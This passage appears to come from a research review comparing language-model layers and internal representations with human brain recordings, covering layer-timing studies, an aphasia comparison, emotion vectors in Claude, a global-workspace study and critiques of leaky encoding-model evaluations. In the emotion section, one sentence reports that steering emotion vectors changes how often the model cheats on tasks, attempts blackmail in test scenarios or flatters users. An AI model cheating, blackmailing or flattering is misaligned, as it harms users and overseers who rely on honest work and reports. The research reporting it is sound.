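The correlation can also be high even if the layers don't peak one after another. If the first 24 layers all peaked at one delay and the last 24 at a later one, the correlation would be 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus. Three equal groups with evenly spaced delays would give 0.94. Goldstein and colleagues found groups of layers that peaked together, and suggest that the recordings may be too coarse to separate those layers' peaks.

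The researchers also tested whether early and late layers predict activity only because they resemble the best layer, which was layer 22 in the inferior frontal gyrus. For each word, they removed the part of a layer's vector that pointed in the same direction as the best layer's vector. The order remained, and they concluded that each layer contributes unique information. But this control can leave shared information in place. If a later layer contained the same information rotated by 90 degrees, the control would remove nothing, even though a regression could use either layer equally well. A better test would be to predict each layer from layer 22 across all words and keep only what the prediction missed.

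For comparison, the researchers built vectors from four traditional levels of linguistic description: speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well, and the order of their peaks was not statistically significant. With only four levels, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so the lack of a significant order is weak evidence against the traditional hierarchy.

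### The order depends on context

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* found the same kind of order in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. It used nine layers per model and ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting model activations from brain activity. When the researchers averaged the peak times over nine models, the correlation with layer depth was 0.99. The lowest correlation for a single model was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL.

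The correlation depended heavily on the amount of preceding text. When Llama 3.2 3B received each word without context, the correlation was 0.19, which is not significant. With 1,000 words of context it was 0.93, and most of the increase came within the first 50 words. Each word passes through every layer in both cases, so depth alone does not produce the order. The order more likely comes from information from earlier words, which builds up as the vector moves through the layers.

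This information may also affect the times the researchers measured. They used the middle of the period during which the score stayed within 5% of its maximum, not the moment when it peaked. If two layers both reach that range 350 milliseconds after a word begins, but one stays there until 450 milliseconds and the other until 650, their times would be 400 and 500 milliseconds, even though they started together. Information about a whole phrase remains relevant for several words, so layers that carry more of it could predict well for longer and therefore have later times.

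Next-word prediction does not seem to fully explain the result. The researchers divided the words into quarters by how predictable they were to Llama 3 8B. The correlation was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter and 0.83 for the least predictable, and the peak times did not differ significantly between these quarters. This agrees with the result for unpredicted words in the inferior frontal gyrus.

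Untrained models did not show the order, but their predictions were so poor that any peak times would be unreliable. In the Pythia family, the correlation was 0.44 (not significant) for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion. The order also appeared in Mamba, which carries information from word to word in a recurrent state instead of using attention, so the order is little evidence that the brain does something like attention.

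### Do layers follow the route through the cortex?

In the anatomical version of the claim, which concerns location rather than timing, early layers should match sensory areas, and late layers should match areas that combine information over longer stretches. fMRI suits this test because it covers the whole brain.

Neighbouring layers are similar, which is a problem here too. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) partly avoided it by studying what attention heads add to the residual stream instead of the accumulated total. The study used BERT, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and fMRI from 63 people who listened to stories, and it controlled for speech sounds, word rate and silence. The heads' combined outputs predicted brain activity about as well as the full residual-stream vectors did, although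 the two were almost uncorrelated.

Heads that predicted similar patterns across the cortex tended to come from similar layers and to look back a similar distance in the text. Look-back distance was one of the properties that mattered most. So the effects of depth and context are hard to separate even in the contributions of individual heads.

*The Mind's Transformer* divided each block more finely, into the 13 intermediate states mentioned in the first section. Early attention states tended to match sensory areas and feed-forward states association areas. Ordinary hidden states, the residual-stream vectors that most studies use, were the best predictor in fewer than 10% of voxels in language regions and fewer than 4% in sensory regions.

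Those low percentages are not very surprising. If all 13 states predicted a voxel equally well and only noise separated them, each would rank first about 8% of the time. A state can also rank below first in most voxels while predicting them nearly as well as the best state. *The Mind's Transformer* reports that combining features from all the states helped most in the primary auditory cortex, where it raised the correlation by 0.111 to 0.467, and less in areas that process meaning.

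Many models rotate the two vectors that an attention head compares, called the query and the key, by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. In *The Mind's Transformer*, rotated queries were the best predictor in 74% of auditory voxels, far above chance, compared with 8% for unrotated queries. The paper calls this a neurobiological validation of the rotation. But the models received only text, so the rotated queries must be predicting the response to sound through something that varies with the sound, perhaps the timing of words.

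Later areas also matched later stages only along the route from the primary auditory cortex to the middle temporal gyrus. From there through the language network, the relation levelled off. An order within blocks is also hard to combine with an order across them. A model with 32 layers goes through the same stages 32 times. If each stage corresponded to a place in the cortex, activity would have to travel from sensory to association areas 32 times for every word.

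### Recordings that do not show the order

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the anatomical order in three languages. They used the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT to predict fMRI recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. For most pairs of layers, prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the two layers in most of the 416 brain regions.

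The layer that predicted a region best usually stayed the same when the researchers resampled the participants within one language, but the regions with a stable best layer in one language were unrelated to those in another. Early layers fitted best in part of the temporal lobe in Mandarin, in frontal regions in English and in occipital regions in French. Differences between layers were similarly small with GPT-2. With Mistral 7B they were larger in some regions, but there was no steady progression from sensory to higher areas.

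The vectors themselves did change steadily with depth, and neighbouring layers were the most similar. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that the regressions rely on information about word meaning that persists through all layers. This is supported by the finding that static word vectors predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT did. However, in 46 regions, BERT's last layer explained some activity that its input vectors could not.

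Their design may have hidden some of the order. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and in the MEG results the order became clearer with more context. Averaging fMRI signals over whole regions could also have blurred local differences. They point out that earlier studies measured "hierarchy" in different ways. Some compared the input vectors with one deep layer, some mapped each region's best layer, and others related layers to distance from sensory cortex. Studies that agree on one of these measures may not agree on the others.

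The primary auditory cortex does not fit a simple order either. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), the average fit over the whole cortex peaked in the middle layers of three models, but while participants listened, the fit in the primary auditory cortex rose again near the output layers. Hong and colleagues found that the best layer varied in an organised way from region to region, but it was relatively earlier in larger models. The middle layers of a small model and a large one may therefore correspond to different stages of processing.

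### Sentences and phrases

A direct test of a shared order would locate the same linguistic operation in the brain and the model. An, Song and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* by playing Mandarin speech to 26 patients while recording from electrodes inside their brains. The speech ran at four syllables per second, with two syllables to a phrase and four to a sentence, so brain activity that follows phrases should repeat twice a second, and activity that follows sentences once a second.

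The researchers treated the text given to six language models as if it also arrived at four syllables per second, and searched the models' feed-forward neurons for the same rhythms. As a control, they shuffled the word order so that no phrase or sentence pattern repeated.

In the models, layers with more sentence neurons also had more phrase neurons, with a correlation across layers of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the model. In the brain, sites that tracked phrases became less common from the primary auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, while sites that tracked sentences became more common. The shares of phrase and sentence sites were not significantly correlated across regions (−0.17 in the left hemisphere and −0.20 in the right). With 12 regions, a correlation of −0.17 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.68 to 0.45, which is below the lowest correlation in the models.

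The contrast is real, but its cause is uncertain. A layer whose neurons respond strongly to any regular pattern would have many neurons of both kinds, even if the model handled phrases and sentences separately. The measurements also differ in scale, since each electrode picks up a population of cells while the model analysis counts single artificial neurons.

Neurons that tracked phrases and sentences were also concentrated at different depths in different models. They were most common in the early layers of the Gemma models, the middle layers of GPT-2, and the late layers of the Llama models and GLM-4. Yet the MEG study found a similar order of peak times in GPT-2 XL, Gemma and Llama. Models that process grammar at different depths can therefore share an order of peak times with the brain, so this order does not identify which operation takes place at each layer.

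## Do brain-wide states have counterparts inside language models?

The encoding models in the previous two sections compare a brain and a language model word by word. Neuroscientists also study states that last longer than a single word and involve many brain regions, such as rest, mood and alertness. A transformer has no obvious equivalent, because it computes only while it has tokens to process. Researchers have still compared language models with the resting brains of people with aphasia, with the way people rate emotions, and with a theory of how information becomes conscious. Only the comparison with aphasia used brain recordings.

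### From nine brain networks to an energy landscape

Aphasia is a loss of language ability, usually after a stroke. People with one type, Wernicke's aphasia, speak fluently but often make little sense and have trouble understanding others. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) saw a resemblance between this speech and the fluent but wrong answers language models can give, and asked whether activity inside the models also resembles brain activity in people with aphasia. They used resting-state fMRI, which records people doing no task, from two public datasets.

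| Group | People | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|
| No stroke | 63 | Control |
| Stroke without aphasia | 15 | Control |
| Anomic aphasia | 52 | Expressive |
| Broca's aphasia | 130 | Expressive |
| Conduction aphasia | 46 | Receptive |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 6 | Receptive |

Of the 52 people in the receptive category, which is supposed to cover comprehension problems, 46 have conduction aphasia. Clinicians usually describe conduction aphasia as difficulty repeating words, with comprehension largely intact.

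The researchers averaged each person's signal within nine large networks, such as the visual and auditory networks. At each moment, they marked a network as active (+1) if its signal was above the whole-brain average and inactive (−1) if it was below. Nine networks with two values each can form 512 patterns. The researchers then gave every pattern σ an energy,

E(σ) = −Σ_i h_i σ_i − Σ_(i<j) J_ij σ_i σ_j,

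where h_i reflects how often network i is active and J_ij how strongly networks i and j tend to be in the same state. They chose these 45 numbers so that, if each pattern occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E), the model reproduces the average activity of every network and every pair. "Energy" here is only a measure of rarity, with common patterns at the bottom of the landscape and rare ones at the top.

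For two networks with h = 0 and J = 1, the two patterns in which they agree have an energy of −1, and the two in which they disagree have an energy of +1. Each agreeing pattern is therefore e² (about 7.4) times as common as each disagreeing one. The landscape has two valleys, "both active" and "both inactive". If the networks switch one at a time, activity can move between the valleys only by passing through a higher-energy pattern in which they disagree.

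With nine networks, a valley floor is a pattern with less energy than each of the nine patterns that differ from it in one network. Watanabe and colleagues call each valley an attractor. They simulated a random walk of 100,000 steps on each person's landscape and measured how long the walk stayed in each valley (dwelling time) and how often it moved between each pair of valleys (transition frequency). They summarised the spread of each measure with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For example, if the walk spends 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of its time in four valleys, the coefficient for dwelling time is 0.72.

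People with expressive aphasia had lower Gini coefficients for dwelling time than stroke patients without aphasia, and among people with Broca's aphasia, lower values went with less fluent speech (a correlation of 0.56). People with receptive aphasia instead had higher Gini coefficients for transition frequency, and higher values went with poorer comprehension (−0.53).

These properties belong to the simulated walk and don't depend on the order of events in the brain. The fit uses only averages for each network and each pair of networks, so shuffling a person's patterns in time would give the same landscape. Any nine signals with the same averages would also give that landscape, even if they had nothing to do with language.

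### Does a language model rest after it answers?

Watanabe and colleagues applied the same analysis to ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese model. They grouped units with similar activity in each model into nine clusters, to match the nine brain networks, and marked a cluster as active when its activity exceeded its average over time. Both Gini coefficients were higher in the models than in people with expressive aphasia or no aphasia, and close to those in people with Wernicke's aphasia.

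Only six people in the study had Wernicke's aphasia. The researchers base the similarity partly on a nonsignificant difference in dwelling time between GPT-2 and this group (t = 1.5). If each of the 200 texts given to GPT-2 counted as one case, the difference would be about 0.6 standard deviations, which is not small. The models also differed clearly from the controls in dwelling time, whereas people with receptive aphasia hardly did, so the models do not share receptive aphasia's distinctive pattern on that measure.

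The comparison also assumes that a model's activity after it has answered resembles that of a resting brain, but GPT-2, Llama and LLM-jp-3 were still generating text. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first 20 tokens of a text and recorded its activity while it wrote another 1,004. They made Llama and LLM-jp-3 keep writing after the models had marked the end of a text. Scans of people talking would be a closer human comparison.

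ALBERT comes closer to having activity of its own, because all its layers share the same weights and the researchers could apply them repeatedly without new input. They did so 200,000 times, although the model normally applies them 24 times. The vectors of different tokens synchronised within a few hundred steps. This repeated application is a proper dynamical system, but it is very different from what ALBERT does when it processes text.

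It is also unclear which steps the researchers analysed for GPT-2 and LLM-jp-3. They say they analysed steps 10,000 to 60,000, to exclude both the influence of the input and the later period in which activity stopped fluctuating. But the GPT-2 recordings have only 1,023 steps and the LLM-jp-3 recordings have 4,095, so this window cannot apply to them.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic commissioned, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache regard transformers' lack of self-driven activity as a key difference from brains. They argue that without such activity, a model cannot reproduce the signatures of consciousness that appear in a resting brain and break down under anaesthesia.

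ALBERT also weakens the link between the resemblance to receptive aphasia and wrong answers. It was trained to fill in masked words, not to write replies, so it does not produce the fluent errors that prompted the study. If it still resembles receptive aphasia, the resemblance probably has another cause, possibly the clustering. The clusters depend on the residual stream's largely arbitrary axes, so a rotated but otherwise identical model could give a different landscape. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and the clustering.

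Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that strokes and faulty training data may cause errors in different ways, and that language models write more cohesively than people with Wernicke's aphasia speak. Their study used real brain data, but the people scanned and the models did not process the same text. At most, it shows that two sets of nine signals have similarly uneven correlations.

### Emotion directions in Claude

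Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the residual-stream vectors within each story, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

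v(emotion) = average over its stories − average over all emotions.

Some of these vectors also responded to features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran PCA on emotionally neutral text, took the leading components that together explained half the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector.

The vectors responded to meaning, not only to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, and only the dose varied. In late layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at dangerous doses than at safe ones.

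The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated calm emotions from intense ones. Psychologists call these dimensions valence and arousal. For 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

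However, the space has more than two dimensions, because 59% of the variance lies outside these components. Given the two percentages, the participation ratio of the whole set must be between about 6 and 11. The percentages describe differences between averaged emotions, so they don't show how much of the model's total activity concerns emotion.

To test whether the model uses the directions, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

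They then added an emotion vector to the residual stream at the tokens that described half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of comparisons with one that previously had the same score, and one that lost 303 would win about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding the vector correlated strongly with the emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model cheats on tasks, attempts blackmail in test scenarios or flatters users.

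These results show that the model uses the directions. But in the preference test, the researchers changed only how the model represented particular options, so the results don't show that steering puts the model in a mood. The vectors they added were also large, at half the typical length of the residual stream at those layers.

### A feeling that lasts

An emotional state in a person or an animal can persist after its cause has gone. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude and did not find it. The emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, though late layers did carry some context forward. For example, the "happy" vector was less active during a sentence about an anniversary party when the user had earlier said the marriage was going badly than when the same sentence followed a statement that it was going well.

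The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. A language model may not need a persistent state, since attention can retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

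There is direct evidence that a brain can hold an emotional state in ongoing activity along a single dimension. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice that were watching other mice fight. The population's activity stayed near a line, and the researchers interpret position along that line as the intensity of an aggressive state. When they used light to stimulate neurons that contribute to the line, activity moved along it and persisted. When they pushed activity off the line, it quickly returned. The activity therefore passed the disturbance test for an attractor, but the study covered only one small region of the brain.

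Adding one of Claude's emotion vectors to its activity changes what the model does, but nobody has shown that the activity then stays at its new position. The word "arousal" also has different meanings in the two systems. The shifts that Dahmen and colleagues found in the visual cortex of running mice reflect the animal's bodily condition, while the arousal axis in Claude separates words such as "outraged" from words such as "nostalgic".

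The geometry of valence and arousal has a simpler explanation than a likeness to the brain. People use words for similar emotions in similar contexts, and a model trained on their writing will learn those similarities. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the geometry surprising, and expect that a simple text-embedding model, which turns passages into vectors, might reproduce it from the same stories or even from the emotion words alone. The human ratings come from people who use the same language, so the match between the ratings and the model's geometry may reflect what the people and the model both learned about the words.

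The researchers decline to infer that the model feels anything, and they note that its mechanisms may be quite different from emotional circuits in the brain. They recorded no brain activity. Researchers could scan people reading the same stories and test whether the emotion vectors predict brain activity better than word vectors and the human ratings do. If the emotion vectors did predict it better, the match would be harder to attribute to vocabulary.

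### A workspace made of words

According to global workspace theory, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of these systems. Anthropic says in its summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this theory inspired the paper's experiments.

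The method, the Jacobian lens mentioned in the first section, starts from words that a model could say. For each layer l, the researchers averaged the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer's vectors,

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t),

over 1,000 prompts, all token positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Unlike the Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed, these include the influence of other tokens. Multiplying J_l by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A strong activation along the direction for "spider" means that the model is disposed to say "spider" at some point, though not necessarily next.

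The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. At any moment, the J-space part of a vector is a sum of at most about 25 of these directions, but the choice of directions changes from token to token, and in the middle layers the directions together span most of the residual stream. The J-space is therefore not a residual-stream mode, or even a linear subspace, and counting its dimensions would give a small number at a single moment but a very large one over many texts.

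The model uses these directions in its reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for an "ant" component, the answer became 6. Swaps like this produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

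The J-space holds little of the stream's variance, at most 10% beyond what random directions would explain. To test whether it matters more than this suggests, the researchers split various concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part at the same strength. A comparison that keeps only the strongest principal components can easily miss the inside part, just as it can miss the brain-predictive directions.

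### Capacity, broadcast and ignition

The researchers tested the J-space's capacity by having the model read lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held about six of those already read at any point, with only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, so the model seemed to represent the category. When a new category began, the old one disappeared within a few words. Dehaene and Naccache compare this capacity with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory.

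Broadcast means that many processes can use the same information. When the researchers exchanged "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed to match. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also silenced the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best relayed J-space content between tokens. The rate at which Claude reported a concept they had inserted then fell from 54% to 9%, while its next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions.

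Routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space after a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, the model uses the character counts described in the third section to break lines without placing them in the J-space, but they appear there when someone asks how long a line is.

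The theory predicts a sudden transition in the brain called ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away. To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it moved sharply towards one country or the other.

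This shows that the model settles on one interpretation, but a sharp choice does not require a workspace. A network that repeatedly applies nonlinear functions can turn a small difference into a large one, and any classifier has a decision boundary. Ignition in the brain also involves signals that return to earlier areas and sustain activity there, whereas information in a transformer only moves forward through the layers. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this difference and add that they found no clearly separate specialised systems for a workspace to connect.

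### Is the result built into the method?

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* argues that the method is nearly circular because the lens selects whatever a model is disposed to say, so the model should be expected to report what the lens finds. The article also objects to how the researchers placed the workspace in the middle layers. They exclude the last layers, where the lens mostly shows the next word, and admit they drew this boundary partly after seeing the results.

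The objection is strong for verbal report but weaker for the other tests. The definition of the lens doesn't require a swap to change the answer about an author without changing the language of the text. One could still explain this result without invoking a workspace, by supposing that the model stores a language's name separately from its grammar.

In the invited commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also attribute the broadcast results partly to selection. The lens selects directions with large effects on the output, and these are likely to have large effects inside the network as well. A useful control would be a set of directions that affect the output just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

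They separate three claims contained in the word "workspace". They think the evidence shows that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form one unified stream with shared rules for entry. The study also does not show the separate modules described in the original theory.

Useful intermediate words appear in several models, but the sharp division into early, middle and late layers reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not appear in all of them. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but takes no strong position on the parallel with the brain. His explanation is that storing an intermediate result in one consistent format is efficient when many parts of a network use it. *J-Space* (2026) shows "spiders" appearing in the middle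 layers of a small Gemma model before the answer, although this demonstration reads the activations without changing them. The Intrinsic Perspective points to an early analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division, and the Anthropic researchers note that it is more gradual in some models.

Neuroscientists also dispute the theory. Mudrik et al. (2025) cite evidence that a study's methods predict which theory of consciousness it will support, regardless of its results. Choosing representations because the model can report them is one such method, and it favours a theory that ties consciousness to report.

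The workspace study borrowed a theory but measured no brain activity. Dehaene and Naccache suggest giving models the tests that neuroscientists use on people. One is trace conditioning, in which a person learns that one stimulus predicts another after a gap of a second or two. They report that this learning requires awareness, but that people can learn without awareness when the two stimuli overlap. Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, proposed an equivalent for Claude, in which the last word of a sequence depends on the first, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when there was a gap but not when the two words were adjacent. Researchers could give people the same sequences while recording their brain activity, and test whether the J-space predicts activity after ignition better than the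 rest of the residual stream does.

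## When is a good prediction of brain activity misleading?

Anything that changes along with the brain signal can raise an encoding model's score, including the passage of time, the length of a sentence and its place in a paragraph. A high score can therefore mislead the many researchers who read it as a sign that a language model and a brain process language in similar ways. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a high score supports a claim about shared processing only if the activity the model predicts reflects core elements of language processing.

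### How neighbouring samples leak

Brain signals change slowly, especially the blood flow that fMRI measures. Suppose each sample in a recording has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it. An analyst who holds out samples and predicts each one by copying the sample before it gets a correlation of 0.9 without using any information about what the person heard.

A shuffled split assigns samples to the training and test sets at random, which makes such copying possible throughout the recording. If a fifth of the samples go to the test set, about 96% of those test samples have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. When both neighbours are in the training set, averaging them raises the score to about 0.95, provided the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step.

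A contiguous split holds out a continuous stretch of the recording. Copying the nearest training sample gives a correlation of 0.35 for a test sample ten steps away and 0.12 for one twenty steps away. Only the edges of the stretch leak much, and the analyst can trim them. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, compared these options on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Shuffled splits scored substantially higher than contiguous ones, and trimming the edges lowered the scores a little further.

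A language model's vector for a sentence depends on the sentences before it, so sentences from one passage tend to have similar vectors. If the brain signal happened to be high throughout a passage, a regression fitted to three of its sentences will predict a high signal for the fourth. This is similar to copying the signal from the other three sentences, although the encoding model does not copy samples directly.

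### Three datasets, analysed again

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models on three datasets. They reported that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, and that in one dataset it accounted for all the variance that any model could be expected to explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* and found that these results depended on shuffled splits.

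To measure the leak, they built a baseline that encodes only which samples are close in time. Each sample gets its own coordinate, and a filter spreads part of that coordinate's value to neighbouring samples in the same passage. The second sentence of a four-sentence passage might become (0.3, 1, 0.3, 0), with zeros for every other passage. If only that sentence is in the test set, the regression can combine what it learned from the first and third. If the whole passage is in the test set, the regression has learned nothing about those coordinates, so the baseline has to score zero.

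With shuffled splits, GPT-2 XL did not predict brain activity significantly better than this baseline in any of the datasets. With contiguous splits, the baseline's score fell to zero, as intended. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but remained significantly above the baseline's.

Hadidi and colleagues then asked what accounted for the remaining score. They tried two simple features, the position of a sentence or word within its text and the word rate (the number of words per sentence or per scan). For one dataset they added GloVe, a set of static word vectors.

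| Dataset | Participants and task | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit that closeness in time explains (shuffled splits) | Share that simple features explain (contiguous splits) | Where GPT-2 XL added significantly to the simple features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 people reading short passages | Over 80% | Over 85%, with GloVe | 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 (ECoG) | 5 people reading 52 sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
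| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 people listening to 8 stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | No regions |

The language model explained little brain activity beyond what the simple features already explained. It scored significantly higher than they did only in the Pereira data, and only with two of the three ways of turning token vectors into a sentence vector. Results were similar for three other language models, including one from the Llama family.

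The last column probably understates what GPT-2 XL contributes. Each voxel in the Pereira data has data for between 243 and 627 sentences, so a small real improvement could miss significance. Hadidi and colleagues also acknowledge that noisy data and few samples put large models at a disadvantage, since a regression on 1,600 coordinates overfits more easily than one on five. In the Blank data, GPT-2 XL explained almost no variance, so the percentage there is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero.

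Position may also be more than a nuisance variable. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up a sentence's meaning. A word-count feature will predict this rise whether the brain is tracking position or meaning.

The choice of split affected how layers and models compared, as well as the size of the scores. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would tend to pick one that scored among the worst with contiguous splits.

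The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction also disappeared with contiguous splits, unless the comparison included static word vectors, which do badly at both. Models that read only from left to right had appeared better because of the shuffled splits and the common practice of representing a sentence by its last token, which in the Pereira data is always a full stop. With last-token representations and contiguous splits, left-to-right models significantly beat models that read in both directions in 51% of comparisons. Averaging or summing over all the tokens instead reduced this to below 10%.

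### What defenders of brain scores reply

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, calls an earlier version of this critique "unequivocally correct" about the errors but warns against applying it to the whole field. Most published encoding studies that Nastase checked, including those by Antonello, Hong, Kumar and their colleagues, used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Nastase co-authored two of these studies, but the count by Hadidi and colleagues is consistent with this. They found shuffled splits in eight studies, including only one of the 28 they reviewed that used other datasets.

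Nastase's second objection is that the three datasets are small and unusual. Two of them use isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little context. All the analyses are also limited to regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords. A voxel can meet this criterion by responding strongly to every sentence, which leaves a model few differences between sentences to predict. In larger datasets, with around 100 people or several hours of stories per person, other researchers did find that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better.

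The published article limits its conclusions to the three datasets and describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. It also fixes a smaller leak that Nastase had noticed. The earlier version standardised the features using all the samples, including the test set, while the published one uses only the training samples.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to reconcile the findings on next-word prediction. The study, which has Schrimpf as a senior author and uses stricter tests than the 2021 study, followed eight Pythia models through training on about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores and next-word prediction improved together for roughly the first 2 billion tokens, and then the relationship faded. So a sample of models will show a correlation if it includes very weak ones, but may not if all of them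 are competent. In the analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, the static word vectors served as the weak models.

Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that correlations between language models and fMRI responses remain after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity. The paper also reports that these correlations are specific to models trained on human language. These results make it less likely that high-dimensional vectors would fit any brain data equally well.

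*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trains language models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same texts well. The altered models did worse on language tests, especially tests of meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that brain alignment is crucial for linguistic competence. The result suggests that brain scores reflect more than timing and sentence length, because removing only that information should do little harm to a model's grasp of meaning. But it does not show that a model needs to resemble a brain. Information about which words occur in a sentence helps to predict brain activity and is also necessary for understanding the sentence, so removing it would harm both prediction and understanding.

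### What an untrained model controls for

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the prediction score depends on training. The untrained network's vectors still identify each word, and they can also contain some information about its position and the words before it.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran this comparison with whole topics held out, which halved the trained models' raw scores in the Pereira data. Untrained models still reached about 50% of the trained models' scores. To find out why, they compared different kinds of small untrained networks. Networks that combined several words did better than those that used only the last token, and even averaging over words helped. In a transformer, combining attention with position information gave the best result.

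Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted similar scores as a sign that the transformer architecture is somewhat brain-like, but position offers a simpler explanation. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Holding out whole topics does not remove position information, since every passage has a first sentence and a second one. Position and word rate may also explain why an untrained GPT-2 predicted many voxels in the experiments by Paris and Finn, though nobody has tested this on their data.

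As another control, AlKhamissi and colleagues feed a trained model random tokens while keeping the brain recording the same. The brain score should then drop because the model no longer receives the text that the person read, and it did drop when they used regression.

### What a noise ceiling controls for

Even a perfect model could not predict the noise in a recording. Researchers therefore estimate how well any model could do, usually by predicting one person's activity from the activity of other people who received the same text. AlKhamissi and colleagues extrapolate this estimate to an infinitely large group of other people and report

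normalised score = raw correlation / ceiling.

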